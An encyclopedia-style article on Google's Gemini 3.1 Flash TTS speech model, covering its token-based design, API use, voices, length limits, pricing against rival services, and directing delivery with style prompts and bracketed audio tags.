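# Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, Google's text-to-speech model of April 2026

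## What Google released, and how speech models came to take direction

Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS is a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into spoken audio. Google released it on 15 April 2026 in preview, meaning that customers could use it before general release but its behaviour and limits might still change. Google's research laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini family of AI models, in which "Flash" marks a faster and cheaper tier. A user supplies a transcript of the words to speak and can add directions in ordinary language, such as a request for a nervous tone or a slower pace. Google has since replaced the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS, which Rechis and Cowen (2026) introduced in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*.

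SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS model offers unparalleled control over AI voices* (2026) listed the ways to use the model on the day of its launch. Developers could call it from their own programs through the Gemini API or try it on the Google AI Studio website. Businesses could use it through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning. Everyone else could use it in Google Vids, the video editor in Google's office suite, Workspace.

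The model reads voiceovers in Vids. Google (2026) added 30 voices there on launch day and made them available to all Workspace customers, individual subscribers and people with personal Google accounts. Someone making a video can type an instruction such as "Read this like you're excited", or put [pause] or [laugh] into the script. Google said Vids supports 24 languages, but it counted English twice, among both the eight languages Vids already offered and the 16 it added. The model itself covers more than 70.

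Google described the model in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, a post by a product manager and a research engineer (Meshram and Gubin, 2026). The post called it the company's most natural and expressive speech model so far and cited an Elo score of 1,211 on a leaderboard built from blind listener votes. The main new feature was the audio tag, a short direction in square brackets that the writer places in the transcript where the delivery should change. AI Studio also gained controls for describing a scene, giving each character a profile and adding notes on pace, tone and accent. Developers can export these settings as code and reuse them in other projects.

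Google's speech models had already accepted plain-language directions for almost a year when Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS came out, so SiliconANGLE overstated the change when it contrasted the new model with its "robotic predecessors." An earlier change in how software generates sound had made such directions possible.

### From phonemes to audio tokens

Older speech synthesisers worked in stages. The first stage cleaned up the text, expanding "Dr" to "doctor" or "drive" depending on the sentence, and converted it into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. The second predicted the acoustic features of the phonemes: how long each one lasts, how the pitch moves, and how the energy spreads across high and low frequencies over time. A third component, the vocoder, turned those features into a waveform, the series of values that drives a loudspeaker. Some systems skipped much of this and joined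 fragments of one person's recorded speech. During the 2010s, neural networks took over the stages and the sound improved greatly, but many systems kept the stages separate.

The string of phonemes passed from the first stage to the second specified what to say but almost nothing about how to say it, which made the voice hard to direct. Developers could usually mark up the text to adjust the quantities that the system exposed, for example to raise the pitch by a tenth or insert half a second of silence. But they could not give an instruction like "Sound tired, but hide it" unless engineers had recorded and labelled a tired voice in advance.

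The alternative came from language models, which generate text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Applying this method to sound requires a vocabulary of sounds, which a neural audio codec supplies. *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024) describes Google's codec, SoundStream, which compresses a recording into a sequence of audio tokens and then rebuilds the recording from them. Each token is a discrete unit representing a short stretch of sound, and the tokens preserve the speaker's timbre and prosody (rhythm, stress, pitch and pauses). Google's *AudioLM* (2022) generated sound by predicting such tokens. It was trained only on audio, without transcripts, and learned to produce plausible speech and piano music.

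A text-to-speech system also needs the text. In the simplest version of the idea, the model reads the text first and then predicts the audio tokens in order:

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},x)$$

Here *x* is the written input, *a_t* is the audio token at position *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens in the recording. Each token depends on the text and all earlier audio tokens. The codec's decoder then converts the full sequence into a waveform. The model normally draws each token from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same text can produce different readings.

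In the formula, *x* can hold a direction as well as the words to be spoken, provided the training data pair descriptions of a delivery with recordings that match them. The prediction of every later token then depends on both, so a speech model can take direction without a separate control for each emotion. But this also means the model can confuse directions with the transcript, because both reach it as text and it learns only through training which words to speak and which to follow.

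Compression makes the method practical. An uncompressed recording with 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample takes up 384,000 bits per second. The codec that Borsos and colleagues built for their 2024 dialogue system needs as few as 600 bits per second. Two minutes of conversation come to a little over 5,000 tokens, or roughly 42 a second, whereas a model working on the raw waveform would have to predict 24,000 values a second. The tokens are grouped by slice of time. The first tokens in each group carry phonetic and prosodic information, and the last ones carry fine acoustic detail. The system produced the full two minutes in under three seconds on one of Google's own chips.

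That system took a script that marked each speaker's turn. Google's researchers first trained it on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then on a much smaller set of unscripted conversations between voice actors, including their "umm"s and "aah"s. From these conversations it learned to switch speakers reliably and pause in realistic places. Google used this line of research in NotebookLM, a research tool in which two synthetic hosts chat about a user's documents. The results sounded like people talking, but in October 2024 Borsos and colleagues still listed finer control over prosody as future work.

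Google has not published the design of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, so this account describes a family of methods that the model probably uses. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview*, gives the limit on audio output in tokens, which is consistent with this account. The model's codec, how its tokens divide up the sound and what speech Google trained it on are unknown.

### The Gemini 2.5 previews

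Google next moved speech generation from specialised systems into its general-purpose models. Gemini 1.5 could transcribe, translate or summarise a recording, but it answered in text. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that Google trained the following generation to produce audio too, for both text-to-speech and spoken dialogue. The team credits this to more pre-training data, spanning more than 200 languages, and better training in the later stages. Such models are also trained on a vast amount of text, which seems likely to help them connect a phrase like "somber and serious" with a way of speaking, though Google has offered no experiment that tests this.

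Google announced the first Gemini text-to-speech previews at its developer conference in May 2025, one based on the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and one on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, presented support for two voices in one recording as a first of its kind, and mentioned that the models could whisper and switch languages. *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) put the number of languages at 24. A few weeks later, *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* (Bapna and Sainath, 2025) explained that developers could control style, tone, emotion and pace by describing what they wanted, and could correct the pronunciation of particular words. It recommended Pro for complicated prompts and Flash for cheaper everyday work.

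Google replaced both previews in December 2025. *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities* (Solovyev, 2025) reports that the revised models followed pace requests and style prompts (plain-language instructions that set the delivery of a whole passage) more closely, and kept each character's voice more consistent when speakers alternated. The announcement offers a handful of demonstrations and some praise from customers but no measurements, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge from it.

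In one of those demonstrations, Solovyev gave the May and December versions of the Flash model the same instruction, to read as the storyteller of a mystery novel who starts out nervous and accelerates into excitement and relief. The passage describes someone struggling with a locked door and finally getting in. The prompt specifies the moods and their order, but the point in the passage where the nervousness gives way is left to the model. A writer who wants the change to come at an exact word can only describe the spot in the prompt.

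Audio tags address that gap and are the clearest advance in control that Google announced in April 2026. The other large change, at least nominally, was the growth from 24 languages to more than 70. The 2.5 previews already offered much of what else the launch post described, including dialogue between several speakers and control through natural language. The 2.5 generation had Pro and Flash versions, but Meshram and Gubin introduced only a Flash model.

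### Reciting a text and holding a conversation

Google had released a similarly named model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, three weeks earlier. Its model card (a short document on a model's makeup, testing and limits) is dated 26 March 2026. The Live model also produces speech, but it is designed to hold a conversation. Given the written question "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?", the TTS model should read the question aloud, while the Live model should answer it.

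The table below shows how far this difference extends. It draws on the developer pages for the two models, the TTS page and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, except for the entry on Live's thinking, which comes from its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026). Function calling is the ability to send requests to other software, such as a booking system, and thinking is the reasoning a model does before it responds.

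| | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text, images, audio, video |
| Output | Audio | Text and audio |
| Works through the Live API, Google's interface for real-time exchanges | No | Yes |
| Function calling | No | Yes |
| Thinking | No | Yes |

The two models are therefore tested differently. With thinking set to high, the Live model scored 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a system follows instructions and stays consistent over a long spoken exchange, and 90.8% on a spoken version of ComplexFuncBench, a set of travel-booking tasks that require chains of function calls. It scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, which asks questions about the content of audio clips. These scores measure understanding and reasoning, not how well either model reads a page aloud, so they do not apply to the TTS model despite the shared name.

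Some launch coverage conflated reading text aloud with holding a conversation. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote of users directing the style of "chatbot responses". A developer can use Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS to build a talking chatbot, but a separate language model has to write each reply before the TTS model can read it out. This lets the developer check or change the words before anyone hears them, though it usually means a longer wait. Google made the same distinction in the previous generation, when Bapna and Sainath described real-time dialogue and controllable text-to-speech as separate offerings with separate models to choose from.

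### The model's stated basis

Google DeepMind says in the card for Flash Live that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, its large general model of November 2025, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data and hardware. According to trade-press reports that draw on Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, that model is also based on Gemini 3 Pro. The shared 3.1 Flash name and close release dates make this plausible, though the Live card covers only the Live model.

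If the reports are right, we know the broad type of network but little else. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and a "mixture of experts" routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so a very large model can run with a moderate amount of computation. Gemini 3 Pro accepts text, images, audio and video, but its card lists only text as output. Google must therefore have added speech generation later, and the base model's card does not explain how.

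The meaning of "based on" is also unclear when a Flash model derives from a Pro one. The Gemini Team explains that Google made the Flash and smaller models of the 2.5 generation by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the predictions of a larger one. Google may have done the same here, or it could equally have started from the weights of Gemini 3 Pro and trained them further on speech. The phrase on the Live card is compatible with both.

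## From request to audio: voices, speakers, length limits and cost

To get a recording from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, a developer sends Google a short request over the internet. The smallest useful request has four parts: the name of the model, the text, an instruction to return audio, and the name of a voice. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the May 2026 version of its developer guide, uses the text "Say cheerfully: Have a wonderful day!" and the voice Kore. The first two words are a direction and the last four are the transcript, but nothing in the request marks the boundary.

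Google's cloud platform also offers the Cloud Text-to-Speech API, which takes the text and the style prompt in separate fields, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini-TTS* page. That page names only the 2.5 models, but Replicate, which sells access to other companies' models, offers the same two fields for 3.1. Developers who use Vertex AI can also set the temperature, a number above 0 and up to 2 that controls how random the output is. A low value makes repeated readings of the same text more alike.

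By default, Google returns the whole recording in one response, encoded in base64, which represents binary data as ordinary characters and makes it about a third larger. The decoded audio is raw PCM, a list of measurements of the sound wave. It has a single (mono) channel with 24,000 16-bit measurements a second, which takes up 48,000 bytes a second, or 2.9 megabytes a minute.

Raw PCM lacks the header that specifies the sampling rate, sample size and number of channels at the start of a WAV file. Jangwook Kim, who reports a series of live test calls in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS: Production API Guide for Developers*, warns that a player expecting a WAV file will produce noise or silence. Google's sample code therefore adds the header before saving the file. The 3.8 models return a finished WAV file by default. One of Kim's test recordings was 528,000 bytes long and lasted about 11 seconds, as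 expected for the stated format.

### The 30 voices

Google supplies 30 prebuilt voices, many named after stars and moons, and describes each with one adjective. Google Cloud classifies 14 of the voices as female and 16 as male.

| Female | Female | Male | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achernar (soft) | Kore (firm) | Achird (friendly) | Orus (firm) |
| Aoede (breezy) | Laomedeia (upbeat) | Algenib (gravelly) | Puck (upbeat) |
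| Autonoe (bright) | Leda (youthful) | Algieba (smooth) | Rasalgethi (informative) |
| Callirrhoe (easy-going) | Pulcherrima (forward) | Alnilam (firm) | Sadachbia (lively) |
| Despina (smooth) | Sulafat (warm) | Charon (informative) | Sadaltager (knowledgeable) |
| Erinome (clear) | Vindemiatrix (gentle) | Enceladus (breathy) | Schedar (even) |
| Gacrux (mature) | Zephyr (bright) | Fenrir (excitable) | Umbriel (easy-going) |
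| | | Iapetus (clear) | Zubenelgenubi (casual) |

The adjectives used to describe the voices are a loose guide. Google calls Fenrir excitable, while Kim calls it authoritative. Google describes Kore as "firm", and Kim describes it as "neutral, clear". Listening to the samples in AI Studio is a better way to choose a voice. According to Kim, the API has no call that lists the voices, so developers have to copy the names from Google's documentation or AI Studio.

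Kim reports that all 30 voices work in every language the model supports, and the model detects the language from the text.

Google has not explained how the model uses the name of a voice. If it fits the general account of such systems given earlier, it would use the voice name, along with the written input, to predict every audio token. The voice and the style prompt would then both shape the sound, and they can conflict. Google advises picking a voice that already suits the intended delivery, such as the breathy Enceladus for a tired, bored character.

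### Two speakers in one recording

A request can assign two voices instead of one. Each line of the script begins with the speaker's name and a colon, and the settings pair each name with a voice. In Google's example, the settings give the voice Kore to Joe and Puck to Jane, and the text opens with an instruction to perform their conversation. The names in the settings must match those in the script, because the model uses only the names to assign each line a voice.

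Google's interfaces have different rules for speaker names. One script in Google's developer guide has a speaker called "Dr. Anya". Google Cloud allows only letters and digits in a speaker's name, so a developer who moved that script to the Cloud Text-to-Speech API would have to rename her.

The same example shows how Google expects developers to produce dialogue in bulk. A text model first writes about 100 words of podcast conversation between Dr. Anya and Liam, two excited herpetologists, and the program then passes that script to the TTS model. The first request has to specify the speakers' names, or the script may use names that don't match those in the voice settings.

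Kim tested the feature with a short exchange between two speakers, Alice (Aoede) and Bob (Charon), and got two clearly distinct voices. Audio tags also worked inside the dialogue.

Without this feature, a developer has to cut the script into turns, request each turn separately with the right voice, and join the recordings in order. Joining them is easy, because raw PCM recordings in the same format can follow one another in a file. Making the result sound like a conversation is harder, because the developer has to choose the length of every pause, and the request for each line includes no information about how the other speaker sounded. When the model generates both voices in one pass, it predicts each token from earlier tokens that include the other speaker's, so it can fit the timing and tone of a reply to the line before it. This follows from the general method, but Google has published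 no comparison of dialogue made in one pass with dialogue joined from separate recordings.

Generating a 40-turn conversation in one pass also takes one request instead of 40, which matters because Google sets tighter rate limits on preview models. The total cost is almost the same, since the audio is about equally long either way, but corrections are more expensive. If one ten-second line in a five-minute dialogue goes wrong, replacing it costs half a cent in a recording assembled from separate requests, while generating the whole dialogue again costs 15 cents.

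A single request can use at most two voices. A story with a narrator and two characters needs three, so the producer must either split it into several requests or use one voice for two parts.

### How long a recording can be

Google's developer page for the model lists limits of 8,192 input tokens and 16,384 output tokens. The input limit covers both the directions and the transcript. The output limit matters more to most users because it caps the length of a recording.

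Google Cloud also states a limit in seconds for the 2.5 models. A recording can run to approximately 655 seconds, just under 11 minutes, and Google truncates anything longer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Text-to-Speech* lists the same two token limits for that model as for 3.1, and Replicate gives the 655-second cap for 3.1 itself. The two figures fit together if each second of speech takes 25 tokens:

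$$\frac{16{,}384\ \text{tokens}}{25\ \text{tokens per second}} \approx 655\ \text{seconds}$$

Google's price lists for the Gemini API and for Google Cloud both state that rate, 25 audio tokens per second.

Some trade-press reports cite Google's model card for different limits, 16K and 32K tokens. Both numbers match figures in the TTS documentation. The output limit of 16,384 tokens rounds to 16K, and the developer guide gives 32K as the context window of a TTS session, which is the total input and output the model can handle at once. A full input and a full output total 24,576 tokens, which fits within that window. Part of the confusion may come from the card itself, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a single card for Flash Live and TTS together, updated on the day of the TTS launch. A figure in it could therefore belong to either model.

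The reports could instead mean an input limit of 16K and an output limit of 32K. That would allow recordings of almost 22 minutes, twice the cap that Google Cloud and Replicate give. The limits on the developer page are safer to plan with.

Kim's measurements are harder to reconcile with Google's figures. Three test recordings used 281 tokens for 8.76 seconds, 295 for about 9.2 seconds and 352 for about 11 seconds. Each works out at 32 tokens a second, so a measurement error is unlikely. At that rate the model would reach its output limit after 512 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes, which is the maximum length Kim gives. The 655-second cap supports Google's figure instead. Google's software may count tokens at one rate when reporting usage and another when enforcing the limit, but Kim's clips were too short to test this. Requesting a ten-minute reading would show which rate the limit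 uses.

A narrator who reads English at 150 words a minute gets through about 900 characters a minute, counting six characters per word including the space. Eleven minutes of speech therefore takes a script of about 1,600 words, or just under 10,000 characters. If a token averages four characters of English, the input limit of 8,192 tokens allows about 33,000 characters, enough for more than half an hour of speech. Google can therefore accept a script in full but return a recording that leaves out the ending.

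The Cloud Text-to-Speech API has lower length limits. It accepts at most 4,000 bytes in the text field and 4,000 in the prompt field. English letters take one byte each, so the text field holds about 4,000 characters of English, or around four and a half minutes of speech. Devanagari characters, used to write Hindi, take three bytes each, so the field holds only about 1,300 of them.

A 90,000-word novel lasts ten hours at the same reading speed. It would need at least 55 requests through the Gemini API, or about 135 through the Cloud Text-to-Speech API. A producer would use more, because Google recommends splitting anything longer than a few minutes to keep the quality steady.

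### What an hour of speech costs

Google's price list for the Gemini API puts the model at $1 per million text tokens of input and $20 per million audio tokens of output. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* still showed the same prices in late November 2026, two months after the 3.8 models came out. Ten minutes of speech is 600 seconds, or 15,000 audio tokens at 25 a second:

$$15{,}000 \times \frac{\$20}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.30$$

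The script for those ten minutes adds about a fifth of a cent to the cost. Even a long style prompt costs very little, so writers have no financial reason to keep their directions short.

If Google bills at the rate Kim measured, the same ten minutes would use 19,200 tokens and cost 38 cents. They would also exceed the output limit and need two requests. An hour would cost $2.30, compared with $1.80 at Google's stated rate. Kim advises developers to budget for 30 to 35 tokens a second until the preview stabilizes.

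Google halves both prices for batch jobs, in which a developer submits many requests together and collects the results later, so ten minutes of audio costs 15 cents. A free tier covers ordinary requests but not batch jobs. Google uses content submitted on the free tier, but not in paid requests, to improve its products. That could rule out the free tier for an unpublished manuscript or a customer's private messages.

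Doolpa's *Google Launches Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS With Audio Tags and 70+ Languages* (2026) understated the model's standard price, listing $0.50 for input and $10 for output. Those are the model's batch prices and also the standard prices of Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, so the mistake could have come from either. VoiceRadar's *Google ships Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 200 audio tags* gives the correct price for 3.1 but lists the same price for 2.5 Flash, and concludes that Google added the new controls at no extra cost. On Google Cloud's price list, 3.1 costs twice as much as 2.5 Flash and the same as 2.5 Pro.

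Comparing the model with its rivals takes a conversion, because many speech services charge by the character of text. At 900 characters a minute, an hour of English speech takes 54,000 characters. A service that charges $30 per million characters therefore costs

$$54{,}000 \times \frac{\$30}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$1.62$$

for an hour. The table applies this to two of Google's other speech products, at Google Cloud's November prices, and to three competitors. The competitors' rates are those that VoiceRadar collected in April 2026, so they are second-hand and may have changed since. VoiceRadar's own estimates of cost per minute are unreliable (it describes 3 cents as about twice 0.6 cents), and the table uses only its per-character rates. The Gemini rows leave out the text input, which adds a cent or two an hour.

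| Service | Listed price | One hour of English speech |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $20 per million audio tokens | $1.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, batch | $10 per million audio tokens | $0.90 |
| Google Chirp 3 HD | $30 per million characters | $1.62 |
| Google Neural2 | $16 per million characters | $0.86 |
| OpenAI TTS-1 | $15 per million characters | $0.81 |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | $30 per million characters | $1.62 |
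| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | $60 per million characters | $3.24 |

At standard prices, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS is in the middle of this group. It costs a little more than Deepgram's model and Google's Chirp voices, more than twice as much as OpenAI's basic model, and a little over half as much as ElevenLabs' Flash. Customers who can wait for their audio can use batch processing, which brings the price close to that of the cheapest model.

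The two successors to Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS cost less than it does, and still will after their prices double on 1 January 2027. Until then, Google Cloud charges $9 per million audio tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, or 81 cents per hour of audio, and $6 for Flash-Lite, or 54 cents per hour.

These comparisons depend on the speed of the reading, since Google charges for the audio Gemini produces and the other services charge for the text. On a per-character service, a meditation script full of long pauses costs the same as a brisk news bulletin with the same number of characters, but Google charges as much for silence as for speech. Gemini costs the same as a service charging $30 per million characters when the text is read at 1,000 characters a minute, or about 167 words. It is cheaper for faster readings and more expensive for slower ones. A minute of spoken Chinese or Japanese also takes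 far fewer written characters than a minute of English, which favours the services that charge by the character.

Chirp 3 HD can be cheaper for small users because Google Cloud gives away the first million characters a month, enough for about 18 hours of English narration. Google Cloud has no free allowance for the Gemini speech models. Google also charges for retakes, so a producer who generates every passage three times and keeps the best version pays $5.40 for each finished hour.

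### What the model cannot do

The model accepts only text, so a user cannot supply a recording to show how a line should sound, or upload an interview to get a version in another voice. A video editor who needs each word's start time for subtitles has to run a speech recogniser on the finished recording, because the model returns only audio.

Besides function calling, the model lacks several other features common in Gemini models, according to Google. It cannot run code, search the web or a set of files, look things up on Google Maps, or open a web address. An application that reads articles aloud therefore has to fetch the article and extract the text first.

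Google does not offer caching for the model either. Caching lets a developer store a long passage of input and pay a reduced price each time a request reuses it. Without it, an audiobook producer who attaches the same 500-token description of the narrator to all 135 requests for a novel pays the full input price each time, which adds about 7 cents for the whole book.

Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, in its October 2026 version, lists 3.1 as having neither voice design, which creates a new voice from a written description, nor voice replication, which copies a real person's voice from a recorded sample. With 3.1, a company cannot give its telephone line a voice that no competitor has, and an author cannot narrate a book in a synthetic copy of their own voice. Users can use a style prompt to request an elderly, hoarse or Scottish version of Kore, but they always start from one of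 the same 30 voices. Google added both functions in the 3.8 models, where replication requires a recording of the speaker's consent as well as the sample.

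## Directing delivery with prompts and audio tags

A style prompt for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS can be as short as "Say cheerfully". Google also encourages much longer prompts that describe a character, a place and a mood before the transcript.

### From the scene to the single word

Google's developer guide divides a long style prompt into labelled parts. The Scene describes where the character is and what is happening there. The Audio Profile gives the character a name and a role, such as radio DJ or news reporter. The Director's Notes describe the delivery, usually its style, pace and accent. A Sample Context can add background, and the transcript follows under its own heading. Audio tags within the transcript then change the delivery at specific points.

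Google's main example has the model speak as Jaz, a fictional London radio host. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced it in a launch-day blog note, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, and called the prompting guide "surprising, to say the least". The table gives the length of each part of the example, including headings but not tags.

| Part of the prompt | What it specifies for Jaz | Words |
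|---|---|---|
| Audio Profile | The host's name and the title "The Morning Hype" | 7 |
| Scene | A bright glass-walled studio at night, with Jaz bouncing to a backing track | 77 |
| Director's Notes | An audible grin, punchy consonants, a fast pace without gaps, a Brixton accent | 78 |
| Sample Context | The kinds of radio and event work that suit Jaz | 27 |
| Transcript heading | Where the spoken words begin | 1 |
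| Transcript | A burst of on-air chatter | 53 |

The prompt therefore has about 190 words of direction for 53 spoken words, which last roughly 20 seconds.

Much of that direction describes things a listener can't hear, such as a moonlit skyline or a large mixing desk. Google expects the model to use its general knowledge to work out how a person in that room would talk. If the model works as the first section outlined, the scene could affect every moment of the recording. Google has published no comparison of the same script with and without a scene, so the size of the effect is unknown.

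*A Practical Guide to Prompting Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, by voice-agent developers at LiveKit, reports that describing a scene made the speech more realistic. A bare label such as "customer service rep" did little. A more effective prompt described a clinic's front desk in the late afternoon, with a calendar open and a pen in the receptionist's hand. The guide gives no figures for the improvement.

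Google recommends the Director's Notes most strongly of these parts and says a writer can skip the rest. It advises describing the effect on the listener in some detail, because a sentence about making people feel part of a huge community event works better than "energetic and enthusiastic". It also warns that too many strict rules can make the performance worse, but doesn't explain how to tell when a prompt has too many.

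A long prompt can also contradict itself. Jaz presents "The Morning Hype" and is supposed to wake up the nation, but the scene takes place at 10 p.m. Google itself advises keeping the whole prompt coherent. The contradiction probably does little harm here because the role and the scene both call for energy, but a gloomy scene paired with a cheerful transcript would matter more.

Wording can also backfire. When LiveKit's developers asked for a dropped, quiet voice and "no rush" in a sympathetic reply to an upset customer, the result was flat and lifeless. They now avoid "quiet", "flat" and "careful" and use phrases like "warm and sincere". The prompt apparently has to ask for feeling in a quiet apology, which a human actor would add without being told.

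In a two-speaker script, the style prompt can direct each speaker separately. One of Google's examples uses a single sentence to make the first speaker sound tired and bored and the second excited and happy. The writer can also add a fuller profile of each speaker, but the model then has more text to keep separate from the dialogue.

The copy of the Jaz prompt that Willison posted has two audio tags in its transcript, [excitedly] at the start and [shouting] before "Turn this up!" Under the Director's Notes, the speaker should project strongly without shouting, so the [shouting] tag is a deliberate exception for the end of the script. Meshram and Gubin describe tags as a way for a speaker to depart from the general settings mid-sentence.

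### Audio tags

*Guide to prompting Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech)* (Ding and Davaajav, 2026) sets out Google Cloud's rules for the bracketed tags. Each tag goes exactly where the delivery should change. Text or punctuation must separate tags, because adjacent tags can cause system errors. Tags are in English even when the transcript is not, as in the guide's French thriller scene, which uses [cautious], [whispers] and [gasp]. Instructions about accent go in the style prompt.

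Google's developer guide is less strict about language, recommending English tags only "for best results". Google also doesn't seem to apply the rule on neighbouring tags strictly. Google Cloud's *Genmedia Voice Director*, a set of instructions for AI agents that write prompts for the model, includes a version of the Jaz script with [short pause] directly before [excitement], and [laughs] directly before [amusement]. The model may accept such pairs most of the time. A writer who wants two effects at once can put both in one tag, as Google does with [sarcastically, one painfully slow word at a time].

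Ding and Davaajav put the number of supported tags at more than 200. Most of those that Google names fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | [determination], [awe], [nervousness], [frustration], [bored] | Changes the feeling of the words that follow |
| Pace | [slow], [fast], [very slow] | Changes the speed of the words that follow |
| Pause | [short pause], [medium pause], [long pause] | Inserts a silence of roughly a quarter of a second, half a second, or a second or more |
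| Vocal sound | [laughs], [sighs], [gasp], [cough] | Inserts a sound that is not a word |

Some tags are hard to classify. Ding and Davaajav list [whispers] with the vocal sounds, although their examples use it to whisper whole sentences. Replicate counts whispering as a style, along with shouting and a robotic voice. Tags such as [like a cartoon dog] describe an entire character.

Google has not said how long a tag's effect lasts, which matters more for an emotion than for a sigh or a pause. In Ding and Davaajav's example of an audio description for a film scene, the narrator starts with [neutral], switches to [whispers] for a nervous man in a diner, and returns to [neutral] when the door opens. This suggests that a style continues until another tag replaces it. In their example of a bank's fraud alert, however, [slow] comes before the last four digits of a card and [positive] before the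 next sentence. No tag restores the normal speed, so the model has to infer that only the digits should be read slowly.

Google's developer guide says that no complete list of tags exists and encourages experiments, so the figure of 200 is also not a limit. Nipun Batra (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS: Audio Tags, English and Hindi in One Notebook*, tried several tags the day after launch. He had the voice Kore read one sentence plainly, then again with [excitedly] at the start and [whispers] before the second half. He reports that the volume dropped at the whisper. English tags also worked in Hindi sentences. After trying [like dracula] and [storyteller, slow], he concluded that the model treats any phrase in brackets as a free-form instruction.

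His Dracula clip is weak evidence for that conclusion. The transcript already spells "want" as "vant" and includes the phrase "how you say", so some of the accent would have come through without the tag. He also made no untagged version for comparison. The whisper is stronger evidence because nothing else in that text would make a voice go quiet.

LiveKit's developers found that their own tags for pace, volume and character worked well, but that [apologetically], [measured], [helpfully], [softly] and [carefully] all sounded flatter than the tags they kept using. They attributed this to sparse training data for emotions outside Google's documented set. That explanation is doubtful, because they recommend six tags as documented ([warmly], [thoughtfully], [gently], [cheerfully], [soft laugh] and [sighs]), and only [sighs] appears in the May 2026 version of Google's developer guide. The difference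 they heard may be real, but a writer cannot predict it from Google's published examples and has to test each new tag by ear.

Punctuation also affects how Gemini reads tagged text. LiveKit's developers first ended each tagged fragment with a full stop, which makes some other models speak more slowly, but Gemini sounded choppy and robotic. They fixed this by putting commas between tagged clauses and using full stops only at the ends of sentences.

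Tagging a whole book by hand would take a long time. Ding and Davaajav suggest having a text model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, insert the tags before the script goes to the speech model. A producer should then check that the text model hasn't changed the author's words, and can do so by deleting everything in square brackets and comparing the rest with the original.

Checking whether the tags suit the text is harder. LiveKit's developers at first used the same pattern of tags for every customer-service reply, and the voice laughed during an apology. They now sort each reply into one of four situations, such as sympathy or a routine transaction, and allow only certain tags in each. An automatic tagger would need similar rules.

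### One script, three ways

The same short script can go to the model plain, with a style prompt or with tags. In the versions below, italics mark the directions and upright type marks the transcript. The plain version is all transcript:

> The lift stopped between floors. Nobody spoke. Then somebody's phone began to play the wedding march.

The model has to choose the delivery from the words alone. It might read this as a joke, a thriller or a police statement. A style prompt narrows the choice:

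> *Synthesize speech for the transcript below. Tell it as a funny story with a straight face, and let a laugh slip out near the end. TRANSCRIPT:* The lift stopped between floors. Nobody spoke. Then somebody's phone began to play the wedding march.

This version has 26 words of direction for 16 words of speech. It settles the mood, but "near the end" leaves the position of the laugh to the model. Tags fix the position:

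> *[serious]* The lift stopped between floors. *[whispers]* Nobody spoke. *[long pause]* Then *[amusement]* somebody's phone began to play *[laughs]* the wedding march.

Now the laugh should come just before "the wedding march". The amusement ought to begin straight after the pause, but the rule against neighbouring tags means that one word has to separate the two, and the model may still whisper that word. The tags also don't convey the storyteller's straight face, which lasts for most of the script and is easier to describe once at the top. The best request for a script like this would probably combine the style prompt with two tags, one for the pause and one for the laugh.

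### When the model reads the directions aloud

The italics in those examples mark the directions for the reader, but the model receives a single text field in which only colons, headings and brackets set the directions apart.

Google warns that the classifier, an automatic check on incoming prompts, may not recognize a vague prompt as a request for speech. The service may then reject a harmless request as prohibited content, or the model may read the style instructions and Director's Notes aloud. Google does not say how often either failure happens.

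The documented remedy is to open the prompt with a clear instruction to synthesize speech and to label where the transcript begins. Google's Jaz example has the label but lacks the opening instruction. LiveKit's developers use both and consider them essential. They open by telling the model that the profile, scene and notes are for direction only, and that it should speak only the lines under the transcript heading. Without this instruction, they say, the model sometimes read the entire prompt aloud.

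The model sometimes reads parts of the prompt aloud, even when the sections are labelled. LiveKit's developers heard it say "DIRECTOR'S", from the heading that Google recommends, so they renamed that section "PERFORMANCE". In other recordings it spoke the character's name, or began the transcript with a word from the background section just before it. They fixed one of these cases by changing the name Kiara D. to Morgan P. They also stopped quoting words from the transcript in their notes, because a note asking for a small lift at "oh" sometimes made the model read the note aloud, while one asking for a lift "at the opening" did not.

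These fixes came from trial and error, and LiveKit does not report how many recordings each one is based on. They do fit the general explanation, since direction that resembles the script, or sits right next to it, gives the model fewer cues about where the performance starts.

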